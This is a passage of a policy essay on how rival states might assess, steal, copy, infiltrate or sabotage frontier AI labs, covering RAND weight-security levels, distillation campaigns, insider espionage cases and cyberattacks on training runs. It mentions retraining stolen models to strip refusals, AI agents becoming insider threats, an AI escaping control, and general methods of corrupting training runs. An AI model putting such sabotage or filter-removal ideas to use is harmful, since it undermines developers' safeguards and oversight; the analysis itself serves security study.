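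A better sign of approaching danger would be AI that contributes important ideas, because full automation requires AI to decide what to try. OpenAI's September report found that agents did very little high-level planning and that people still set the priorities. In November, staff still complained about the agents' research judgement. They reviewed a sample of ideas from the work on GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This evidence comes only from interviews with some staff, but a foreign analyst should probably take it more seriously than the rise in completed tasks.

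Anthropic publishes a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that its Claude models lead. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the large Chinese news portal 凤凰网, gave Chinese readers the figures by the morning after Anthropic published them. It also explained that Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, and that Claude itself had rated how automated each task was. Because OpenAI counts successful tasks and Anthropic measures how much of the work Claude leads, an analyst can't use the two numbers to tell which lab is closer to full automation.

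A careful analyst could conclude from this that AI is speeding up research at both companies and that neither had fully automated it by autumn 2026, but could not say with any confidence whether full automation was six months or three years away.

### Two ways to be wrong

A government that misreads the evidence can attack a harmless project or fail to stop a dangerous one. In Arnold's examples, American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and suspect a bid for superintelligence, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a powerful new model design because it didn't require new buildings.

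The United States has both underestimated and overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes. Before the 1991 Gulf War it missed much of a large nuclear programme, which inspectors uncovered after the war. In 2003 it invaded to remove weapons of mass destruction that Iraq no longer had. American agencies had studied Iraq closely in the years between, and the earlier failure made them more inclined to assume the worst.

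Even good intelligence leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose one in ten advanced AI projects is dangerous, and an agency raises the alarm about 90% of the dangerous projects and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 projects, the agency will raise nine correct alarms and nine false ones, so an alarm means a 50% chance of danger. If a government attacks whenever it thinks the chance is above 40%, half of its attacks will hit harmless projects.

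Now suppose that only one project in 20 is dangerous. The same alarm then means about a 32% chance that the danger is real, so the government will wait, and about one time in three it will be wrong to. The agency is equally skilled in both cases, so the decision depends on how common the government assumes dangerous projects are, and no government has the experience to know that.

Uncertainty can therefore lead a government to attack or to wait. Leaders who think that domination by a foreign power would be permanent may attack on weak evidence rather than risk acting too late. If they think mostly about the harm a war would do, they may keep asking for better evidence until it is too late to act.

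Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked if it looks close to superintelligence, and so considers striking first. A lab's host state could try to protect itself by hiding the lab's progress and strengthening its defences, but rivals would then have even less information about how close the lab was. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with weak AI of its own, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either stealing the best models or disrupting the work on them.

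## What would a rival gain by stealing or copying the model?

A government that fears falling behind a foreign lab could take a copy of the lab's best model instead of trying to stop the work. Theft would let the rival catch up, at least for a while, but would not slow the leader down. It is also much less likely than an air strike to start a war. The rival could steal the model's weights or use *distillation*, which means training its own model on the answers of the lab's model. Distillation needs only access to the service the lab sells, but it produces a less complete copy.

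Stealing or copying the model would do little to help a rival whose main fear is an AI that escapes control. The lab would carry on as before, and the rival might be running the same dangerous system too.

### How well the labs guard their weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) set out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. A lab at a given level can probably keep out the corresponding class of attacker and all weaker ones. RAND describes the classes roughly by the people, time and money that go into a single operation.

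| Level | Attacker the lab can probably keep out | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
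| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

These budgets leave out the tools and access that an intelligence agency has already spent years building. The agency can reuse them, so one more operation costs it far less than it would cost a newcomer. RAND lists 38 ways of getting at model weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It judges eight of them likely to be infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two strongest, so a lab can be safe from criminals but still vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service.

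The weights take up terabytes, so a lab can make them harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves its systems and watching for large transfers. But the lab also has to keep the model online for its customers, so it can't keep the weights only on machines with no network connection. RAND thought in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would take help from national security agencies.

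On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither had fully reached SL3 and that their security was well below what they would need against China. Reuters said it could not independently verify the story.

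Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a good reason to doubt the exact rating, since an outsider can't see most of a company's defences and could rate them too high or too low. It is a weaker reason to doubt that China could steal the weights, because Anthropic had already conceded in its own August risk report that it couldn't stop some state attackers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary by the security blog ai.rud.is, says the company designed its current protections to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws were out of scope, and Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop such attackers.

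Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the company's safety rulebook, once excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In May 2025 Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Excluding insiders might help explain a rating just below SL3, because RAND expects a lab at SL3 to withstand many of them.

The August report lists ten protections for the weights, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access. Anthropic redacted the caveats on six of the ten. It expects the weights to become harder to protect because it keeps adding computing power from suppliers whose security varies, and because AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences are maturing.

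Better security would also slow the lab down. In Mehta (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Rosen says it would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can see. Researchers who need permission to open a file get less done, so a rival that is good at hacking may slow a lab a little without stealing anything, if the lab takes the threat seriously. The labs have so far mostly chosen speed over security, and the former deputy national security adviser Anne Neuberger thinks the government should require them to do much more.

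Poor defences don't prove that a state has already broken in. The public accusations against Chinese AI companies are about distillation, and the companies would have little reason to put so much effort into that if they had the weights of the best American models. But a Chinese intelligence agency could have stolen weights without sharing them with the companies. Many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

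### What a stolen model would provide

To run a stolen model, a thief would need only enough chips and a description of the model's structure, which RAND thinks the thief might work out from the weights. Running a model costs a tiny fraction of what it cost to make. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, and less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with it. The host state could not undo the theft. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model leaked permanently. Meta lost control of its LLaMA model in 2023, and the French company Mistral lost control of one of its models a year later, both apparently through people who had early access.

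The stolen model would also come without the lab's filters. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to the public with filters that block dangerous requests, and offers Mythos 5, a version with fewer filters, only to invited organisations. According to ai.rud.is, the two have identical weights. Anyone who stole the public model's weights would therefore also have the restricted model, and could retrain it to remove any remaining refusals.

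A spy agency might use such a model immediately. On December 2 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies were a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Faisal points out that an adversary with these discoveries might be able to read a great deal of secret Western data. According to the NSA, adversaries already store intercepted material that they cannot yet decrypt. The discoveries may be in documents and code rather than in the weights, but a thief with the model might be able to rediscover them.

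A rival that stole the model would also learn how far the lab has got. It could test the unreleased model directly, for example by asking it to design and carry out AI experiments, instead of guessing from power bills and interviews. The results could reassure the rival's government if the model were weaker than rumoured, or they could confirm its worst fears.

A rival that stole the weights would still need chips to run many copies of the model. It would also lack most of the know-how for making a better one, such as which experiments failed, how to prepare the data, and how to keep thousands of chips working together for months. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) finds that such knowledge is scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads. That makes it hard to steal all at once, although someone can reveal a particular trick in a short conversation. A stolen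 model that was good at AI research could help the thief reconstruct some of this know-how, so this limit weakens as AI research becomes more automated.

Spies in the Manhattan Project, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy. The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved one or two years. The Soviet Union still had to find, mine and process its own uranium. A state that stole an AI model would likewise have to get its own chips.

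### A thief with a tenth of the chips

The shortage of chips matters most if the stolen model can do AI research. In Hendrycks and colleagues' example, a lab runs 10,000 AI researchers and makes ten years of progress a year. A thief with a tenth of the lab's computing power could run 1,000 copies of the same model and a tenth as many experiments. It would probably make more than a tenth of the lab's progress, because 10,000 researchers get in each other's way more than 1,000 do. If progress rises with the square root of computing power, the thief would make about 3.2 years of progress a year.

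On the day of the theft, the thief and the lab are level. If the lab had been three months ahead, it regains that lead in 13 days. A year after the theft, it is 6.8 years ahead. A thief with half the lab's chips would do better but would still be three months behind after a month.

How much the theft was worth depends on what the rival could have done without it. Here is the gap after a year for a rival that starts three months behind:

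| Rival | Lab's lead after a year |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the chips, never automates | 9.3 years |
| A tenth of the chips, automates by itself three months later | 7.6 years |
| A tenth of the chips, steals the model | 6.8 years |
| As many chips as the lab, automates by itself three months later | 2.5 years |

A rival that was about to automate anyway would gain less than a year from theft. It would gain far more from having as many chips as the lab, even if it stole nothing. Theft helps most if the rival has plenty of chips but could not have built such a model itself, and few countries are in that position. China has capable labs and fewer advanced chips than it wants, so on these assumptions American export controls on chips would do more to preserve the lead than protecting the weights from theft.

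That progress grows with the square root of computing power is only an assumption. If progress were proportional to computing power, the thief would make one year of progress in the first year, no faster than human researchers, and would end it nine years behind the lab. If progress were limited by good ideas rather than chips, the thief would do better than in the table.

A thief that could get in repeatedly would also do much better. If it stole the newest model every month, the lab's lead would grow to about seven months and then drop back to zero. But each theft gives the lab another chance to notice, and the lab would probably shut the thief out after discovering even one break-in. A government with only one good opportunity would have to choose between stealing a less capable model early and waiting for a better one, by which time the lab's defences may have improved.

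### Copying by distillation

Labs routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. A developer that wants its model to write better software can send a stronger model thousands of programming problems, collect the answers, and train its own model to produce similar ones. The developer avoids much of the trial and error that went into the stronger model. American labs forbid customers to build competing models this way, and several don't sell to China at all.

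In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US agency responsible for protecting civilian networks and infrastructure) described the practice in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They say that six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) have extracted billions of tokens, over millions of exchanges, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

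According to the agencies, the companies sent their requests through the labs' own services, cloud providers that resell the models, and intermediaries that hide who the customer is. They also used grey-market resellers called "transfer stations", which get around the ban on customers in China, and saved money by sharing bulk subscriptions among teams of developers. Spreading the traffic made it harder for any one American company to see the whole campaign. The agencies want the labs to share what they know about such traffic and, when they suspect distillation, to alter their answers subtly so that the copy turns out worse.

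The agencies think the Chinese government likely knew about the campaigns, but they do not say it ordered them. Whether it did matters if Washington wants to hold Beijing responsible. It matters less for the balance of power, because the Chinese state can benefit from better Chinese models without running its own operation. China has responded by threatening countermeasures.

The advisory's dates for DeepSeek can't be right as written. The agencies say that DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models by copying from several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025. Those include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release in January. DeepSeek may have used the later data for updated versions, but the dates would still be wrong. This doesn't refute the general charge, which covers five other companies and many other models, but it is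 a reason to be careful with the details.

If the agencies are right about R1, its low cost was due partly to copying and partly to clever engineering. They call DeepSeek's publicly quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of what the company took from American models. A Chinese lab that relies on copying is less likely to leap ahead without warning, since it depends on American companies to make most of the advances first.

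### Why a distilled copy trails behind

A distiller cannot start until the stronger model is available. It then has to collect the model's answers, train on them and test the result, and by then the model's developer may have released something better. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The best Chinese open models trail the American leaders by about three months, which is roughly what one would expect from distillation, though Chinese labs also do a lot of original work that could produce the same lag.

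The copy is also incomplete. It learns only from answers to the questions its developer thought to ask, and it may pick up the style of an answer without the ability behind it. The original model's step-by-step reasoning would be more useful for training, so labs try to hide it. Anthropic shows customers a summary of the reasoning and has a smaller model rewrite some of the comments Claude makes between steps of a task. It tested these defences by training other models on the altered transcripts. ai.rud.is reports that the transcripts were clearly less useful for improving scores on coding and hacking tests, with mixed results in biology. The rewriting covered only Fable 5 in July, and Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust".

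A rival normally cannot distill a model that the lab keeps to itself, and some of the best models are now kept this way. In August, Anthropic disclosed one it calls Model 2. Staff use it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company has no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% against 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). On a broader index of abilities, it was only about a month ahead. Together, these results suggest that it is especially good at the work that matters most for automated AI research.

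A lab nearing decisive capability would have good reason to keep its best model private, both to stop rivals from copying it and to save its chips for its own research. Distillers would then be copying older products while the lab's private models moved further ahead. They might still benefit indirectly if the lab used its private model to improve the ones it sells. They might also reach the private model through a security flaw. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to reach Mythos Preview, a restricted model, and had access for about two weeks. Anthropic said that nobody reached the weights, and it cut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out.

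These limits make stealing the weights more attractive. Anthropic expects theft to become relatively more attractive as it closes off other ways of getting at its models. If the United States stopped distillation while the labs stayed at SL3, China could move from copying products already on sale to stealing private models, which would worry Washington far more.

### Would theft calm a rival or speed up the race?

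Theft could plausibly make war less likely, because a stolen model reduces the coming shift in power that tempts a rival to attack early. In the earlier bargaining example, the rival did better by attacking because the host's chance of winning a war was about to rise from 50% to 90%. If a stolen copy kept that chance down to 70%, Δ in Powell's condition would be 0.2. The left side would then be 0.16, less than the 0.2 on the right, and the rival would wait. Theft would have the same effect as Fearon's "compensation", but without the host's agreement.

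This calming effect lasts only as long as the parity does. While humans lead the research and a new model comes out every few months, a stolen model might keep a rival roughly level for a season, which is long enough to matter in a crisis. Once research is automated, a rival with few chips would fall behind again within weeks of the theft. Its leaders would know this and would have seen for themselves what the technology can do, so they could easily end up more frightened than before.

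If a rival secretly catches up by stealing the model, the host state may make demands based on a lead it no longer has, and the rival may refuse them for reasons the host can't see. Fearon's 1995 paper treats this kind of private information as a cause of war separate from the commitment problem. The rival could reveal that it has the model, but that would expose how it got in, and the host might think it was bluffing.

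If the host does find out, it will probably hurry. A lab that believes it is three months ahead can spend two of them testing a new model for safety, but once it has lost its lead, it will find that much harder to justify to its investors and its government. After the Soviet test of 1949 ended the American nuclear monopoly, President Truman took only about five months to decide to go ahead with a bigger weapon, the hydrogen bomb. The comparison is imperfect, since the test itself alarmed Washington and Fuchs confessed to spying only days before Truman's decision.

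Theft also adds a second project that could go wrong. If the lab's project and the thief's each have an independent 10% chance of ending in disaster, the chance that at least one does is 19%. The combined risk would be lower if the thief were as careful as the lab, because copies of the same model share the same flaws. But the thief might well be less careful, since it would be trying to catch up and would lack the people who know the model's weaknesses.

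The host state could also retaliate. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research what would do most for AI security. The leaders ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI as most important. It is much less clear what punishment that strategy would threaten, since governments rarely go to war over espionage and practise it themselves. Theft of a model with decisive military value might be an exception. The United States might then sabotage or bomb the data centres running the stolen copy, which would fit Burdette and Demelash's finding about states that want to keep a monopoly.

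## What could a rival achieve through the company's staff?

Much of the know-how that a thief of model weights would lack is in the heads of the lab's staff. A rival state could use those people in four ways, and each offers something that hacking does not:

- An employee could copy secrets. Insiders are already past the lab's outer defences and know which files matter.
- An employee could report on progress. Someone who sits in the meetings can tell whether the lab's AI now chooses its own experiments, and whether managers trust the results.
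- An employee could tamper with the work. Researchers have permission to change training code, so a deliberate fault can pass for an ordinary mistake.
- The rival could hire people openly. A former employee can explain why a method works and help to fix it when it doesn't, and this often breaks no law.

### Linwei Ding and Google

The best-documented case of copying is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described how to build the supercomputer that trains models, rather than any particular model. They covered Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of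 chips work together.

During those months Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then began founding his own, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach the international level in computing power.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Under the espionage law, it is enough that the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, as Courthouse News reported of an earlier ruling in the case. The government need not have ordered the theft. But Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions in August because he saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were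 affiliated with the Chinese government, or that Ding meant to give it any secrets. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he thought the evidence merely suggested that Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government".

The theft convictions stood. Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, fined $2,500 and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four investment entities connected with it, which China Money Network lists in *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

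The Ding case is weak evidence that China gained anything, because prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the files to anybody, according to The Wire China. It is better evidence of how exposed a large AI company can be. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Even so, Ding copied files for 11 months and still had his job eight months later. A trained agent could presumably do better.

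### A recorder at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an encrypted audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Nine days later the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025. Executives used the room to discuss technical progress, unreleased capabilities and dealings with the government, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). A foreign analyst cannot learn these things from satellites or securities filings. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, 2026).

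Prosecutors charged the OpenAI engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. They have not charged him with espionage, and he has not yet stood trial. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) summarises the links with Saudi Arabia that prosecutors cited to keep him in custody. They said that a member of the royal family had been recruiting him over WhatsApp for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, that the consulate had offered to help with his bail, and that the Saudi government had bought his wife and infant son a ticket home. These links would fit a spying operation, but they would also fit a government that wanted to hire a talented citizen and then helped him after his arrest.

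In November the judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent, and prosecutors replied that their investigation was incomplete.

### Private gain and state direction

Some insider cases at AI companies involve no foreign state. In August 2025 Elon Musk's lab xAI sued a former researcher, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had stolen secrets about its Grok models to take to OpenAI. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, fired an intern in 2024 for maliciously interfering with a team's model training, and later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). The ByteDance case is the clearest public example of an insider tampering with AI training, and the reported motive was a grievance at work.

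Prosecutors have proved that states recruit staff at companies other than AI labs. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, arranged an expenses-paid trip to China for a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk, then asked him for technical data about jet engines. A jury convicted Xu of economic espionage in 2021, and he received 20 years in prison. In 2022 another jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. He had accepted a luxury watch and $300,000 from a Saudi official who wanted information about the kingdom's critics.

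No court has yet found that a state directed an insider at a frontier lab. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because trials reveal only the people who were caught, and a competent intelligence service tries to keep its sources from being caught.

### Money, belief and fear

States usually recruit sources with money. The Daily Beast reported that in 2025 the FBI accused two Chinese nationals of trying to recruit American military personnel and using dead drops, or hidden packages, to pay sources. Talent programmes are more respectable and offer high salaries, research funding and laboratory space, according to The Bureau's *Former Google Staffer Accused of Funneling Supercomputing Secrets to Beijing*. But a payment that would tempt a sailor may mean little to a senior AI researcher. Li, for example, sold roughly $7 million of xAI shares three days before he resigned, according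 to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). A rival might do better to offer such a person a laboratory to run.

Employees who wouldn't leak secrets for money can still do so out of belief. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb in 1944 because he feared what an American monopoly might lead to. An AI researcher could have the same fear about a lab nearing decisive capability, and might contact a foreign government without being recruited. Hendrycks and colleagues list such "ideological leaks", along with other insider threats, among the problems that technical fixes alone won't solve. Patriotism is another motive. According to the prosecutors' filing, the Saudi royal told Alfozan that his country needed him more than America did.

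Threats are harder to document. In 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three men over a Chinese campaign to force a former official to return from New Jersey. The organisers had flown his elderly father to America to put pressure on him. China also stops some people from leaving. In July 2025 it prevented a Shanghai-born American banker at Wells Fargo from flying home, citing a criminal case. A lab employee who visits parents in China runs some risk of the same treatment. No case of a state threatening a frontier lab employee's relatives has become public, though anyone in that position would have strong reasons to keep quiet.

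Coercion also gives the victim a reason to turn against the recruiter. After the FBI approached the GE engineer, he cooperated and helped lure Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him.

### Hiring as technology transfer

A rival with money can avoid most of these dangers by offering staff jobs, which doesn't require anyone to steal files. In 2025 Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist, and ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui from Google DeepMind to lead basic AI research.

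Knowing what failed can be as useful as knowing what worked, especially to a rival short of chips. Suppose a lab has tried ten ways of training a model to do research, each taking 10,000 chips for a month, and only one worked. A rival trying them in random order would go through four or five failures on average before finding it. A recruit who remembers which one worked would save the rival about 45,000 chip-months. Sharing this may break trade secret law, but the lab would struggle to prove that the rival hadn't made a lucky guess.

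The chip industry's experience suggests that a rival could advance by hiring a company's leading researchers. Liang Mong-song, once a leading researcher at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, became joint chief executive of China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, in 2017. Two years later SMIC was making chips a generation more advanced. The progress was not all due to Liang, because SMIC also had state money, foreign machines and thousands of other engineers.

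The host state has few good ways to stop staff from leaving to work for a rival. California, where most of the leading American labs are, doesn't enforce noncompete agreements. In 2022 Washington barred Americans and permanent residents from helping China make advanced chips without a licence, and it could try something similar for AI research. But such a rule would do little to stop a Chinese citizen who had already gone home.

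### Whom should a lab keep out?

Alfozan's arrest revived calls for labs to hire only US citizens. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, and the investor Shaun Maguire both argued for a focus on citizens, according to a *Washington Post* article quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). In court papers in March, the Pentagon had already cited Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China as a concern.

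Under such a rule, the labs would lose much of their best staff. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Katrina Mulligan, of OpenAI's national security team, said in April 2026 that only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American. She called foreign staff a national strategic asset and asked for a faster route to citizenship for them.

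Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, 400 of them foreign, and that three of the 1,000 are spies, two of them foreign. Dismissing every foreigner would remove two spies and 398 honest researchers, and leave one spy in place. If one in ten of the honest researchers dismissed then went to work for the rival, it would gain about 40 experienced researchers, who could probably tell it more than the two spies would have. The United States made this mistake with the Chinese-born rocket scientist Qian Xuesen. It revoked his security clearance in 1950 and in 1955 let him leave for China, where he led the development of the country's missiles.

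Citizenship is also a poor guide to loyalty, and a citizens-only rule would have admitted both Chenguang Gong and John Rogers. Gong, a dual citizen of the United States and China, transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company working on missile detection, according to the Department of Justice, and received 46 months in prison. Bloomberg's *Ex-US Fed adviser gets 3 years in prison in China secrets case* (2026) reports that Rogers, a former adviser at the US Federal Reserve, was sentenced for lying to investigators who were asking whether he had shared confidential data with Chinese operatives.

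Less drastic screening can still become discrimination by nationality. Under its China Initiative, which began in 2018, the Justice Department charged several academics, including the MIT engineer Gang Chen, in cases that later collapsed. The department ended the programme in 2022, conceding that it had created a perception of bias. The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, and 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers there. Researchers who feel unsafe are easier for a rival to hire, and may be slower to report that a stranger has been asking about their work.

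The labs have mostly tightened checks on staff rather than excluding people. Google and OpenAI now screen new and existing staff more strictly, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by CTech. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) describes counterintelligence training that covers "honeypots", or seduction by spies. Hendrycks and colleagues take insider threats seriously but still want easier immigration for AI scientists. Gekker and colleagues recommend vetting designed for people with access to sensitive AI, and more sharing of classified warnings with the labs, because no company can handle state threats alone.

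A lab would do better to vet staff by their access than by their nationality. It could thoroughly check the few people who can reach the weights or change a major training run, and leave most researchers alone. It would still have to ask about relatives abroad, since a parent in Shanghai or Riyadh gives the government there leverage over the employee. But the lab could hire people with such relatives and offer them help with moving their families and a confidential way to report threats.

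### When AI does more of the research

Automated research would make open hiring less useful to a rival. A departing researcher's knowledge would go out of date much faster, and the newest methods might exist only in the AI's code and records. Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing staff in Britain on paid leave for up to a year before they could join a competitor. If a lab were making as much progress in a year as labs now make in ten, a recruit who had waited a year would arrive the equivalent of ten years behind.

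AI could make copying easier, since an employee with broad permissions could ask an agent to gather and explain the lab's scattered know-how in an afternoon. The lab would also have AI to help defend itself. OpenAI said it had used its own models to work out where the recorder had come from and who had planted it. Gekker and colleagues also warn that AI agents could themselves become insider threats, which would give a rival agents as well as people to subvert.

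If only 20 people understood how the research was going, the lab could watch them far more closely than it can watch 2,000. But each would also be far more valuable to a foreign intelligence service. One disillusioned person among them could reveal whether full automation had begun. The rival's government would then have to decide whether to believe a single source, whom the host state might have sent to mislead it.

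## Could cyberattacks hold back training?

A rival state that can't catch up with a lab through theft or hiring could try to slow it by hacking its training runs. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to get better at such attacks so they don't have to use missiles. Past cases suggest hackers could delay a lab but would struggle to stop it.

### Quiet damage and open damage

Strategy papers describe the possible attacks in general terms:

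- Hackers could corrupt the training data or the weights, so that the finished model is worse than it should be. An insider could do the same.
- They could make chips fail more often, so that the run keeps stopping.
- They could attack the data centre's cooling or power supply and shut it down.

Corrupting a training run can waste weeks of work, because a lab that doesn't notice will keep training a bad model. A power cut is obvious at once and usually wastes less, because labs regularly save *checkpoints*, copies of the partly trained model from which they can restart. If a lab saves one every hour and loses power for two days, it loses at most about two days and an hour of training time. An attack on a power plant might also cut power to nearby homes and hospitals, which would affect whether the attack was legal.

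A data centre that lost its cooling to a cyberattack would have to stop training, but unless the heat ruined the chips, the lab could restart from a checkpoint after the repair. Hackers already attack cooling systems. In October 2026 they overrode the temperature controls on refrigerators at about 350 French businesses, and supermarkets had to throw out spoiled food, according to BagheeraAltered's *Is Iran hacking freezers on U.S. military bases?* (2026). *Trail of Iran's fridge hackers traced to US equipment* (Tahir, 2026) links the attackers to Iran and reports that they also hit American energy and water companies. Another Iranian group wiped data and disabled thousands of devices at Stryker, a medical technology company in Michigan. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, in an article excerpted in Georgia Tech's *NYT Opinion*, says he thinks such attacks are minor disruptions that are normal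 in today's conflicts.

### Would the lab notice?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that quiet sabotage is easy to hide because training is unpredictable even without interference, so a lab with a disappointing new model may blame its own engineers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants states to prevent the development of superintelligence, is more sceptical. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers track a model's performance closely during the main stage of training, so they could well notice the damage long before the run ends and return to the last good checkpoint. MIRI concludes that sabotage would probably delay a project but not stop it from succeeding.

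Published accounts show that large training runs are often disrupted but can recover. Google reported in 2022 that the error rate of its PaLM model had jumped on about 20 occasions during training, at irregular intervals. Each time, engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and skipped some of the data. Meta reported in 2024 that a run on 16,384 chips had stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about eight times a day, mostly because of hardware faults. A few more faults caused by a cyberattack would hardly have stood out. They would also have done little to delay the run, since Meta still spent over 90% of the time training despite all the stops.

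Damage that makes the model worse without stopping the run is harder to notice. Labs can catch some of it because they forecast how a model should perform. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results from test runs that used no more than a thousandth of the computing power, so a large shortfall would have been conspicuous. Forecasts of particular skills are much less reliable. MIRI says developers haven't been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. If sabotage damaged only one such skill, the lab might attribute the weakness to bad luck.

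### How much time an attack would cost

The lab's loss depends mainly on how long the damage stays hidden. If engineers find it after one day, they return to the previous day's checkpoint and lose about a day of training; if they take 30 days, they lose about 30. A rival six months behind would need about six attacks that each went unnoticed for 30 days to close the gap, provided its own work ran undisturbed. If the lab found every attack within a day, the rival would need about 180 attacks.

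Even six would be difficult, because a lab that had just lost a month of work would check its next run more carefully. If each attack stayed hidden for half as long as the one before, the lab would lose 30 days, then 15, then 7.5 and so on. These losses would never add up to more than 60 days, so the rival would still be four months behind.

The loss could be larger or smaller than the time the damage stayed hidden. Engineers might need another week or two to work out when the damage began and which old checkpoints they could trust. But the lab would keep its code and anything its researchers had learned in the meantime, and it could continue other experiments. It could also move the training to another site, as Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

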